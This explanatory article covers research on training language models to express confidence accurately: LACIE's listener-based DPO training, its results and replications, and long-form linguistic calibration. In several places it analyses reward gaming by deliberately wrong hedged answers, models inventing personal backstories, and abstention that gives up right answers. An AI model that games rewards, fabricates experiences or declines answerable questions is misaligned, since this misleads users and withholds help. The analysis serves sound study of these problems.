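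Stengel-Eskin and colleagues blame overconfidence partly on base models learning to continue text without feedback on whether their claims are true or how a listener would interpret them. LACIE uses an answer key to provide the first kind of feedback and the listener model to provide the second. The approach draws on formal models of conversation in which a speaker plans for a listener who chooses from a fixed set of interpretations. LACIE's listener isn't limited to a fixed set and can respond to any feature of the wording.

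### Collecting answers and decisions

The researchers started with 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers. The base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered each question ten times. The prompt asked for one or two sentences that reflected how confident the model was and why it believed its answer. The researchers used random sampling to vary the responses, because LACIE works by comparing different responses to the same question.

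A follow-up prompt with three worked examples then extracted the short answer from each response, usually one to three words, or returned "NONE" if there wasn't one. The short answer counted as right only if it exactly matched one of TriviaQA's accepted phrasings, which a full sentence would almost never do. A right answer in an unlisted form therefore counted as wrong, and if it also sounded sure, training would treat it as an overconfident mistake.

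Next, a program replaced the short answer wherever it appeared in the response. "It was *Batman Returns*. I saw it the week it opened" would become "It was [ANSWER REMOVED]. I saw it the week it opened".

The listener, also the base version of Mistral-7B, received the question and the redacted response. Its prompt told it to pretend it knew nothing about the world, to judge only the phrasing, and to accept the answer if it sounded confident. In the prompt's two examples, both about who wrote *Paradise Lost*, the right decision was "yes" for a speaker who was "100% sure" and "no" for one who admitted to guessing at random.

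The researchers recorded the listener's probability of accepting each response and counted the response as accepted if that probability was above 0.66, the median for the training data. With a cut-off of 0.5, more than half of the responses would have counted as accepted. The median splits them about evenly, which provides plenty of examples of both decisions.

Using the median also makes acceptance relative. A response is accepted if it sounds surer than a typical response from Mistral-7B, so about half are accepted however accurate the speaker is. This probably did little harm here, since the untrained model got 55% of the test questions right. But if a speaker were right 90% of the time, at least 40% of its responses would be right but rejected, and training would treat them as badly worded.

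### Why the listener must not see the answer

The redaction was necessary because the listener did not reliably follow the instruction to ignore its prior knowledge. When the speaker and listener were the same model and the answer was visible, the listener accepted most responses. A model tends to give answers to which it assigns a high probability, so it will probably also assign them a high probability as the listener.

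Without redaction, training would include few rejected responses, and the listener's decisions would depend on the answer instead of the wording. Suppose the listener would also name *Batman Returns* as the film. It might accept "Possibly *Batman Returns*, though I'm really not certain", and training would then penalize the response as a false acceptance even though the hedge was appropriate.

A better-informed listener would cause the opposite problem. It would reject *Batman Returns* however convincing the cinema story sounded, so the speaker would get full credit for a confident wrong answer. Training with either listener wouldn't teach the speaker which wording misleads someone who doesn't know the film.

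Removing only exact matches of the answer can still leave clues. A response that described "the one where she teaches at a tough school" would reveal *Dangerous Minds* even with the title removed. The listener prompt printed in the paper also has a separate line for the final answer, and the program has to redact that line too, or the listener would see the answer there.

Redaction also removes evidence that real readers use. Someone who half remembers the film can judge whether the title sounds plausible, but the simulated listener stands in for a reader who knows nothing about the subject and believes anyone who sounds sure. Both examples in its prompt use explicit markers of confidence, so its reactions to tone, detail and backstories depend on what Mistral-7B learned from its original training text. If people react differently to these cues, the speaker will learn to express confidence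 in a way that suits the simulated listener but not real readers.

### Turning decisions into preferences

Each response is now right or wrong, and accepted or rejected. LACIE ranks the four outcomes like this:

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

The ranking deliberately places accepting a wrong answer below rejecting a right one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that this caution may not suit applications where usability matters more than safety.

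To see how the ranking produces training data, take four possible responses to the Michelle Pfeiffer question, with invented listener probabilities:

| Response | Listener's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "It was *Dangerous Minds*. The song was on the soundtrack." | 0.90 | Right, accepted |
| "Maybe *Dangerous Minds*, but I'm guessing." | 0.30 | Right, rejected |
| "It was *Batman Returns*. I saw it the week it opened." | 0.85 | Wrong, accepted |
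| "Possibly *Batman Returns*, though I'm really not certain." | 0.20 | Wrong, rejected |

Four responses make six pairs. The confident *Dangerous Minds* and the hedged *Batman Returns* are tied, so that pair is of no use. The other five each have a better and a worse response:

| Better response | Worse response | What the pair favours |
|---|---|---|
| Confident *Dangerous Minds* | Hedged *Dangerous Minds* | Sounding sure when right |
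| Hedged *Batman Returns* | Confident *Batman Returns* | Sounding unsure when wrong |
| Confident *Dangerous Minds* | Confident *Batman Returns* | Being right |
| Hedged *Dangerous Minds* | Confident *Batman Returns* | Being right and sounding unsure |
| Hedged *Batman Returns* | Hedged *Dangerous Minds* | Being wrong |

The last pair follows from the ranking, though it looks odd, because a hedge protects the listener from a wrong answer but makes the listener reject a right one. However, training on this pair makes the model more likely to answer *Batman Returns*.

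Ten responses make 45 pairs, so 10,000 questions give up to 450,000 comparisons, but many are ties or compare two responses with the same outcome. If all ten responses to a question are right and accepted, the question provides no pairs. The least common of the five kinds of pair had 2,757 examples, and the researchers cut the others to the same size, for a total of 13,785. Otherwise, the most common kinds would have had the most influence on training.

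### Direct preference optimization

LACIE trains the speaker on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a general method for teaching a model to favour one response over another. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model on people's choices between responses, and a poor reward model can spoil the training that depends on it (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

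The derivation starts with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn rewards into choices. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, then:

chance that the first is preferred = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a reward 1 point higher gives 73%.

Reinforcement learning would look for a model with a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a fixed starting point called the reference model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model has a known form:

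π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is impractical. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

Z is the same for every response to a given question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is how much training has changed the probability of each response. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

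loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β ln[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)])

At the start, the model is identical to the reference, so the expression in the outer brackets is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the hedged *Batman Returns* answer and halves the probability of the cinema story. With β set to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

Each update makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model in the formula replaces a separate penalty for drift. Z cancels only between responses to the same prompt, which is why LACIE compares answers to the same question.

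DPO usually relies on human choices, but in LACIE the answer key and the listener label every pair. The researchers trained a small set of added weights for at most 250 steps. They held out 1,000 responses to 100 questions as development data. During training, they periodically used the listener to check held-out examples and choose the best version of the speaker. The 7-billion-parameter models needed two GPUs, and the largest, with 70 billion, needed four.

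The LACIE paper describes sampling the training responses from Mistral-7B, but it also trains Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model generated the response pairs. If it didn't, they recommend first training it on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. LACIE has a further problem because its pairs reflect which questions Mistral-7B could answer. Llama3-70B can answer more questions, so it should hedge on different ones. A developer who adopts the method would do better to sample responses from the model being trained.

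### When the speaker should sound sure

LACIE ranks the outcomes but doesn't say how much better one is than another. The calculations in the rest of this section are the present author's, not the paper's. Let the two best outcomes be worth 1, a rejected right answer a, and an accepted wrong answer b, where b is less than a and a is less than 1. If the speaker's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

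average if accepted = p + (1 − p)b

average if rejected = pa + (1 − p)

The speaker should seek acceptance when the first average is higher, which means when:

p > (1 − b) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)]

Because b is less than a, the threshold is always above one half. It depends on how bad a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection:

| Right but rejected (a) | Wrong but accepted (b) | Seek acceptance above |
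|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 57% |
| 0 | −1 | 67% |
| 0 | −3 | 80% |

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed the payoffs in the top row to the people who later judged the speaker's answers. In the same instructions, they told these judges to reject any answer they thought was less than 50% likely to be right, which doesn't quite fit the payoffs. Accepting an answer with a 53% chance of being right earns 0.06 points on average, while rejecting it earns 0.205. A judge who used 50% as the dividing line would therefore accept some answers that would earn more on average if rejected.

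The speaker never sees these payoffs during training, and the ranking alone allows any threshold between 50% and 100%. Counting the pairs gives a rough idea of where it might fall. Suppose that, before training, the speaker sounds sure equally often whether it is right or wrong. When a confident answer is paired with a hedged one, the confident answer wins if both are right. It loses if both are wrong, or if it is wrong and the hedged one is right. A confident right answer and a hedged wrong one are tied. The relative frequencies of these cases are p², (1 − p)² and p(1 − p), so confident answers win more often than they lose when:

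p² > (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

This is true when p is above about 62%. The actual threshold could be somewhat different, because cutting the five kinds of pair to the same size changes the proportions, and the updates change during training.

### Credit for a hedged mistake

LACIE gives a wrong answer full credit if the listener rejects it. This makes sense for a speaker that gives its best answer, but a speaker that maximized the payoff could exploit it by giving deliberately wrong answers and hedging. Under the human judges' payoffs, such an answer earns 1 every time, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.20 if the speaker sounds sure and 0.10 if it hedges.

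Tan and colleagues set out to prevent this kind of gaming. One of their conditions implies that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one at the same confidence. LACIE's ranking violates this requirement whenever the listener rejects the answer. A bonus of at least 1 − a (1.5 points with the judges' payoffs) for every right answer would fix this. The bonus would not change the threshold for sounding sure, because the speaker would get it whether or not the listener accepted the answer.

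LACIE's training gives the speaker little opportunity to exploit the problem. The speaker learns from a fixed set of responses, rather than trying out new answers to see which score highest as it would in reinforcement learning, and the reference model limits how far it can drift. Two of the five kinds of pair favour a right answer over a wrong one, and only one favours the reverse. In the paper's tests, accuracy on the questions that the trained models attempted stayed roughly the same. A developer who turned LACIE's ranking into a reinforcement-learning reward would need to be more careful.

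The ranking also doesn't discourage made-up evidence for right answers. "It was *Dangerous Minds*. I saw it the week it opened" would be right and accepted, so training could make the false story more likely. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that LACIE does not address untrue backstories and suggest that developers could build pairs to penalize them.

### Is accepting or rejecting enough?

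Tan and colleagues discuss LACIE alongside two other methods and write, "Neither method satisfies proper scoring". It is unclear whether "neither" includes LACIE, but the objection applies to it. Proper scoring rules reward stated probabilities, and a LACIE speaker need not state a number. The closest equivalent is the listener's probability of accepting the speaker's answer, and training uses only whether that probability is above 0.66.

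If the listener's confidence is 0.70 in one right answer and 0.95 in another, both answers are accepted and they don't form a pair. Training on this data therefore never directly rewards the speaker for sounding less sure of an answer that is 70% likely to be right than of one that is 90% likely.

The cut-off can even reward overstatement. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the payoffs favor acceptance above 57%. The speaker then does better on average if the listener accepts the answer, but the listener accepts only if it gives the answer a probability above 0.66. This cut-off comes from how the listener typically reacts to Mistral-7B's wording, so there is no reason for it to match the chance that an answer is right.

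DPO could preserve some gradation because it penalizes the speaker for moving away from the reference model. Under the formula for the optimal model, with the judges' payoffs and β set to 1, training would multiply the odds of a confident answer over a hedged one by about 1.6 when the chance of being right is 70%, and by 3.2 when it is 90%. With β at 0.1, the multipliers would be about 90 and 99,000, so the speaker would nearly always sound sure in both cases. Either way, a reader who sees only one answer can't tell how often the model would have hedged.

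Whether this matters depends on what the reader has to decide. A quiz player with the judges' payoffs only needs to know whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below 57%, so learning that it is 90% and not 70% wouldn't change the decision. LACIE's ranking suits this reader well because it is designed to get right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected. But someone who needs to be 80% sure before repeating a claim in print should accept the 90% answer and reject the 70% one, and would need wording that distinguishes them.

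The objection is stronger against Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' broader aim of giving the listener a calibrated belief as well as a correct decision. LACIE reduced the listener's calibration error in the experiments, but its training signal doesn't guarantee a reduction.

Simply using the listener's probability as the reward would not solve the problem. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a vision-language model to predict which images people prefer. A second model, the listener, reads the first model's reasoning without its final answer and assigns a probability to the correct image. The first model's reward includes credit for a correct choice plus half of any amount by which this probability exceeds 0.5.

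This distinguishes 70% from 90%, but it rewards overstatement. If the speaker has a 70% chance of being right about which of two images people prefer, it earns an average of 0.07 from this part of the reward by leaving the listener 70% confident, and 0.175 by convincing the listener completely. That suits the paper's aim of producing convincing explanations, but it would be a poor way to teach calibrated wording.

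Tan and colleagues' analysis suggests a way to keep the accept-or-reject decision and still reward calibration. Instead of one cut-off for the listener's probability, a developer could use many, ranging from low to near certainty. The developer would score the answer at each cut-off as in the quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, counting acceptance as answering and rejection as "I don't know". With suitable weights, the total would equal the RLCR reward that Damani and colleagues use, with the listener's probability in place of the speaker's stated confidence.

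Pushing the listener's belief in a wrong answer from 70% to 90% would then reduce the model's reward, because every listener with a threshold in between would switch from rejecting the answer to accepting it. A deliberately wrong answer would gain no reward, even if hedged. But this requires the listener's probability to represent its belief that the answer is right, whereas LACIE's listener is only asked whether the answer sounds confident.

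## What listener-aware training changed

LACIE made models sound less sure of their wrong answers, both to the simulated listener and to a small group of people. It also made them sound less sure of some right answers and decline many questions they would otherwise have attempted.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the trained speakers on 1,000 TriviaQA questions held out of training. Each model gave one response per question, and the Mistral-7B listener from training judged it. The researchers compared LACIE with the untrained base model and with the developer's instruction-tuned chat version. They also trained a copy without the listener, using pairs that favoured right answers over wrong ones. Comparing LACIE with this copy matters most, because it shows what the listener adds.

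ECE and AUROC here describe the listener's probability of accepting an answer. The researchers also report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the listener accepts. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
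| Chat version | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 13.8% |
| Correctness alone | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
| LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |

The listener could infer almost nothing from the untrained model's wording about which answers were right. LACIE raised AUROC by 20 points, compared with only 4 for training on correctness alone. ECE improved much less, so the listener's ranking of the answers improved far more than its estimates of how likely each one was to be right.

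Recall fell sharply, but it fell even further with correctness alone. That training cut false acceptances from 250 to 139 and raised false rejections from 115 to 286. LACIE cut false acceptances further, to 109, with only 173 false rejections. (The paper describes this last change as a 34% increase, but going from 115 to 173 is an increase of 50%.)

The largest model, Llama3-70B, improved the most. For its base version, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.80, ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.14, and recall rose from 0.30 to 0.40. Across the three base models, AUROC was on average 13 points higher with LACIE than with training on correctness alone.

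### Where the advantage shrinks

The chat version of Llama3-8B is the weakest case for the listener:

| | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 2.9% |
| Correctness alone | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 9.4% |
| LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 8.5% |

Training on correctness alone matched LACIE on every measure except recall. The listener ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well for both models, but it rejected 44% of the right answers from the correctness-only model and 17% of those from LACIE. Including the listener in training therefore helped this base model, mainly by keeping its right answers convincing.

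Training on correctness also improves wording, possibly because the right answers in the training data already sounded a little surer than the wrong ones, so preferring right answers also meant weakly preferring their wording.

Prompting a model to give a confidence score with its answer was another strong competitor. The researchers used a prompt from Tian and colleagues (2023) and read the score directly, without a listener. For Mistral-7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.73, almost the same as LACIE's 0.74, but its ECE was three times as high, at 0.36. For Llama3-70B, prompting had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.70 for the chat version trained with LACIE, and did better on ECE (0.09 against 0.15), recall (0.97 against 0.87) and, slightly, precision (0.83 against 0.79).

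Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that the prompted scores were mostly close to 0% or 100%, which can make ECE look good when a model is usually right. That objection doesn't apply to precision and recall. So a developer willing to show readers a percentage could have done about as well by prompting Llama3-70B without training it. However, the prompt doesn't address how convincing the rest of the answer sounds.

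LACIE also had an advantage because it was tested with the listener it had trained against. Training Mistral-7B against a Llama3-8B listener gave an AUROC of 0.65 and precision of 0.62, still above the untrained model but well below the main result. ECE was better, at 0.06. Changing the listener noticeably changed the speaker, which makes it harder to predict from these figures how people will react.

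### Declining to answer

The trained Mistral-7B gave no answer to about a quarter of the questions. The researchers count any response without an extractable answer as an abstention, and most of these were some form of "I don't know".

The trained model mostly declined questions that the untrained model had answered wrongly. The untrained model had been right on 33% of the declined questions and on 62% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, declining gave up about 84 right answers and avoided about 168 wrong ones. The trained model was right on 60% of the questions it attempted, so it seems to have kept nearly all of its knowledge. But its accuracy over all the questions fell from 55% to 45%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call this "trading recall for precision" in their conference abstract.

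One of the lost answers was to the question of which number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. The untrained model correctly named "Upside Down". The trained model replied that it didn't know her work and asked for more information about the album.

The trade-off was less favourable for Llama3-70B. The trained base version declined 33% of the questions, and the untrained model had been right on 47% of those. The chat versions of the two Llama models declined far fewer, 8.5% and 4.6%. The researchers suggest this is because the models' developer had trained them not to refuse questions unnecessarily.

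None of the training examples contained an abstention, so the models did not learn it by imitation. To check whether abstention was related to uncertainty, the researchers took 100 questions that the trained Mistral-7B had declined and 100 that it had attempted, and had the untrained model answer each 40 times. The declined questions produced more distinct answers on average. Training had rewarded doubtful wording on questions like these, and "I don't know" may be the most extreme form of that wording.

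Abstention also complicates the AUROC results. The paper excludes abstentions from ECE but doesn't mention excluding them from AUROC. If an abstention counts as a wrong answer, the listener can easily rank it below a right one, and AUROC rises even if the wording of the attempted answers is no better than before. If every abstention ranked below every right answer, an overall AUROC of 0.74 at LACIE's accuracy and abstention rate would mean an AUROC of only 0.52 on the attempted questions.

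The true figure is probably higher. By the paper's counts, the listener accepted 252 of the trained model's 425 right answers (59%). If it rejected all the abstentions, it accepted about 34% of the wrong answers. For the untrained model, the reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that the listener accepted 76% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones. On these figures, the wording of attempted answers became clearly more informative.

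The counts for the untrained model, though, don't match its percentages. The counts imply that the listener accepted only 49% of its wrong answers, which would mean that training didn't widen the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The higher rate given by the percentages fits better with the untrained model's AUROC of 0.54 and with the listener's average probability of acceptance, which was about the same for that model's right and wrong answers. Reporting AUROC for attempted answers alone would settle the question.

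### The test with people

The human test used 100 TriviaQA questions, each with one answer from the untrained Mistral-7B and one from the version trained with LACIE. The researchers recruited five people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, after a qualifying task that checked whether candidates understood when to accept an answer. These judges played a trivia game in which they decided whether to accept each answer from a "teammate". The researchers dropped cases where the judges said they already knew the answer, which left 79 answers from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one.

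The paper reports three of the four outcomes, and the number of wrong answers that people rejected follows from the totals:

| | Untrained | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Score with the judges' payoffs | 6 | 33.5 |

False acceptances fell by a statistically significant 47%, while the number of right answers that people accepted barely changed. The score uses the payoffs in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' instructions to the judges: 1 point for a correct decision, −0.5 for a false rejection and −1 for a false acceptance. The untrained model's score is 31 + 10 − 32 − 3 = 6.

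A judge who rejected every answer would have scored 23.5 points on the untrained model's set and 22.5 on LACIE's. People who read the untrained model's answers scored well below the baseline for that set, while people who read LACIE's answers scored 11 points above theirs.

These results come from very few judgements. People accepted 76% of the untrained model's wrong answers and 41% of LACIE's. If the judgements were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the drop would be 15 to 55 percentage points. But five people made all of them, so the real uncertainty is greater. Different people also judged the two models' answers to the same question, so one unusually trusting judge could have affected one model's results more than the other's.

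The evidence that people kept accepting right answers is weaker still. Their acceptance rate went from 84% to 81%, but the same rough method gives an interval for the change from a 20-point fall to a 15-point rise. The simulated listener's acceptance of right answers fell by 17 points, from 76% to 59%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues take the human result as a sign that this loss does not carry over to people. It is equally possible that it does, and that the test was too small to detect it.

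The result also depends on the choice of questions. The researchers picked 50 that the untrained model had got right and 50 that it had got wrong, drawing equally from five bands of listener probability. An even split is close to Mistral-7B's real accuracy of 55%, but a more accurate model would give fewer wrong answers for careful wording to help people reject. If a model were right 90% of the time and people reacted to its wording just as they did in this test, they would score about 63 points per 100 answers with the untrained model's wording and 66 with LACIE's. They would score 80 by accepting every answer.

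The counts also don't separate hedged answers from abstentions. When a model replies "I don't know", people have no answer to accept, so some of the 24 correct rejections may have happened without anyone judging the wording.

### Questions that invite mistakes

To find out whether the training carried over to other questions, the researchers tested Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Two judge models rated whether each response was truthful and whether it was informative.

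| | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Correctness alone | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| LACIE | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Truthfulness doubled, though training on correctness alone also produced a little under half of the gain. A model can raise its truthfulness score by answering "I don't know", which contains no false claim. But such replies generally don't count as informative, and informativeness fell by only 9 points while truthfulness rose by 28. Extra abstentions can therefore explain perhaps a third of the improvement, and the rest must come from hedged or different answers.

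Those scores don't show whether the wording was calibrated on the new questions. A model that became more truthful could still state its remaining mistakes just as confidently, and the researchers did not report the listener's ECE or AUROC on this dataset.

### How the wording changed

The researchers also labelled the style of 100 examples by hand, without knowing which model had written them. On questions it got wrong, the trained model sometimes abstained, and it hedged more and gave fewer details than the untrained model, which rarely hedged and never abstained. On questions it got right, the trained model gave slightly more detail than the untrained one. Overall, it also used more explicit markers of confidence, which include both "I'm 100% sure" and "I'm 20% sure".

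Both models answered the Michelle Pfeiffer question incorrectly. The untrained model named *I'm Your Woman* without hedging. The trained model tentatively answered that it was a Batman film, with the caveats that it was not too sure and didn't even know what the film was about.

The trained model could sound rude when it was confident in a right answer. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December, gave its confidence as 100% and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Its confident answers often stressed how easy the question was. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users might find this annoying and leave politeness to future work. Models also invented personal backstories both before and after training. The untrained model, for example, claimed to remember reading about Pearl Harbor in school.

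It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from implicit markers such as tone and detail, which set LACIE apart from training on numbers and hedges. Hedges, percentages and abstentions changed along with tone and detail, and the researchers did not vary them separately. In the Pearl Harbor answer, for example, either the dismissive tone or the stated 100% could have persuaded the listener.

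The limited evidence suggests that the listener separated right answers from wrong ones mainly by explicit markers. The clearest changes in style were in hedging and abstention, while detail in right answers increased only slightly. Prompted confidence scores, which are only explicit numbers, also separated Mistral-7B's right and wrong answers almost as well as LACIE did. But wrong answers lost detail, and people are more inclined to believe longer explanations, so implicit markers may also have contributed. Training a version only on response pairs with no hedges, percentages or other explicit markers could test this. If the listener still separated that version's right answers from its wrong ones, tone and detail would have to be responsible.

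### Attempts to repeat and extend the method

Li and colleagues came closest to an independent replication when they retrained LACIE as a baseline for ConfTuner, their method for training models to state their confidence as a percentage. They applied LACIE to three instruction-tuned models, using HotpotQA questions instead of TriviaQA. They then asked each model for an answer and a confidence percentage, and scored the percentages on five datasets. The test involved neither a listener nor human participants.

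| | Average ECE, untrained → LACIE | Average AUROC, untrained → LACIE | TriviaQA accuracy, untrained → LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 74% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 → 0.34 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 56% → 55% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 63% → 52% |

LACIE's gains were small, and ConfTuner did better on both measures for all three models. ConfTuner also needed only 2,000 responses, compared with LACIE's 100,000. When the models had to label their confidence as low, medium or high, Llama and Qwen had slightly worse AUROC with LACIE than with no training.

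The test favours ConfTuner because LACIE never trains a model to state accurate percentages. A model could use hedges and tone to give a listener well-calibrated beliefs and still be poor at choosing a number. The results are a reason to doubt that LACIE will also fix stated percentages, but they don't contradict the original findings about listeners.

The loss of accuracy is more worrying. Llama's accuracy fell by 20 points on TriviaQA and from 36% to 18.5% on HotpotQA. In the original experiments, the chat version of Llama3-8B dropped only from 62% to 57%. Abstention may explain the larger drops, as it did most of the original one, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model declined a question or got it wrong.

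All three models date from 2024. No one appears to have published a repeat of the human test, or results for LACIE on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Later work has mostly adopted parts of the idea. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train stated confidence. It contrasts numerical calibration against the facts with LACIE's reliance on how a listener interprets an answer. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* also uses a listener model in the reward, but aims to make a model's choices more accurate and its explanations more convincing.

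Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) followed LACIE with *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, which shifts the focus from how a model should sound to when it should change its answer. They had two models debate trivia questions and recorded many ways each conversation could go. They preferred the turns that led to more right answers later and trained models on those preferences with DPO, as in LACIE. The training examples included cases where a model should hold firm and cases where it should change its mind.

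The training had to balance resisting wrong arguments with accepting right ones. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-70B on debates in which half of the arguments pushed towards a right answer and half towards a wrong one. Before training, the model ended up right 58% of the time. Training it only to resist cut this to 32%, because it then rejected good corrections too. Balanced training raised accuracy to 75%. It also stopped the model from backing down when a user asked if it was sure, a question that had cut its accuracy from 73% to 40% before training.

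The paper also tested what made the smaller Llama-3.1-8B change its answer after balanced training. The researchers predicted each decision from several features, including how confident both sides sounded, which they measured with LACIE's listener method. Only the probabilities that the model assigned to the two competing answers made a significant difference, and those alone predicted its decisions with 96% accuracy. A listener that can see the answer and knows something about the subject can apparently learn to judge the claim and ignore the tone, which LACIE prevents by redacting the answer.

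## How to train long answers on the forecasts readers make

LACIE trains on answers of one or two sentences, each centered on a single claim. A generated biography or medical case note contains many claims. The model's confidence may be high for some and low for others, so no single percentage or accept-or-reject decision fits the whole text. The reader may also use the text to answer a question the model was never asked. For example, a doctor might use a generated case note to choose a treatment, and that choice depends on how sure the note makes the doctor of a particular diagnosis.

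In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score the predictions a reader makes after reading the text, rather than the text itself.

### Calibration as a property of the reader's forecasts

After reading a text, a reader can forecast the answer to a related question by assigning a probability to each possible answer. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts lead the reader to make calibrated forecasts. This definition depends on the reader, so the same text can be calibrated for one person and miscalibrated for another.

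The loosest version of the definition covers only the reader's top answer, so top answers that readers give 75% should be right 75% of the time. The strictest version covers the whole forecast, so answers that readers rank second with 15% should also be right 15% of the time.

This approach gives a reason to express degrees of confidence rather than abstain. An answer like "60% condition A, though B or C are possible" gives the doctor diagnoses to test for, which "I don't know" does not.

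### Teaching the model to write graded statements

The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and questions from TriviaQA. They used Claude 2 to turn each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject. An ordinary model answers such a request without expressing doubt, so the first stage of training, called summary distillation, teaches the model to express it.

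For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight paragraphs. Claude then merged them into one summary, expressing confidence in each claim based on how many of the eight contained it. If six of the eight named *Treasure Island*, Claude could give that title a 75% chance. The researchers then finetuned Llama on these summaries, which mix percentages with phrases such as "I am confident" and "I am uncertain".

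At this point the confidence statements reflect how consistent Llama's answers are, not how often they are right. The next stage can correct this because it uses the true answers.

### Scoring a simulated reader

In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original TriviaQA question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. Reinforcement learning then makes paragraphs with higher rewards more likely.

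Using Claude as the reader for every paragraph would have been expensive, so the researchers had it make forecasts for 20,000 questions and trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists every candidate answer in a paragraph, and the other gives each answer a probability.

Because the second model rates each answer separately, its probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Without a correction, a paragraph could score well by making several rival answers sound likely. The reward therefore subtracts five points for every 100 percentage points of difference between the total and 100%, so a total of 150% loses 2.5 points. Band and colleagues prove that any penalty above one point per 100 percentage points makes the reward a proper scoring rule.

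The trained model wrote a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. It gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. It then describes a boy named Jim Hawkins and a search for buried treasure, and ends by calling the story a classic loved by generations. A reader who has to name the book might copy the percentages. Another might take the later details as a sign that the writer really means *Treasure Island*, and settle on 95%.

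| If the right answer is | Literal reader: forecast → score | Swayed reader: forecast → score |
|---|---|---|
| *Treasure Island* | 75% → −0.29 | 95% → −0.05 |
| *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* | 15% → −1.90 | 3% → −3.51 |
| *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 5% → −3.00 | 1% → −4.61 |
| Another book | 5% → −3.00 | 1% → −4.61 |

The right answer is *Treasure Island*, so the swayed reader scores better this time. But if the model wrote many paragraphs with these percentages, and the percentages were accurate, the literal reader would average −0.80 and the swayed reader −1.02. If the simulated reader reacted like the swayed one, training would push the model to leave out the persuasive details or lower its percentages.

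The same two readers show why calibrated forecasts help with decisions. Suppose a wrong answer means a loss of 1 and "I don't know" means a loss of 0.2, so answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The literal reader says "I don't know" and loses 0.2. The swayed reader answers, expecting to lose 0.05 on average, but actually loses 0.25. Band and colleagues draw on earlier work in decision theory to show that if readers' confidence in their top answers is calibrated, they can correctly predict their average losses and can't do better by using a different threshold. This holds for any loss assigned to "I don't know", but only for questions like those on which the forecasts are calibrated.

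The reward also makes it hard for a model to score well by answering wrong on purpose. Under a plain logarithmic reward for stated confidence, a model can get the top score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under this reward, a paragraph that names only wrong books leaves the true title with no probability and gets the lowest score, about −9.2 after the researchers cap the penalty.

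However, each paragraph is scored on a single question. The claims about Jim Hawkins don't directly affect the score, so the reward does little to train the model to state its confidence in them accurately.

### What the training achieved

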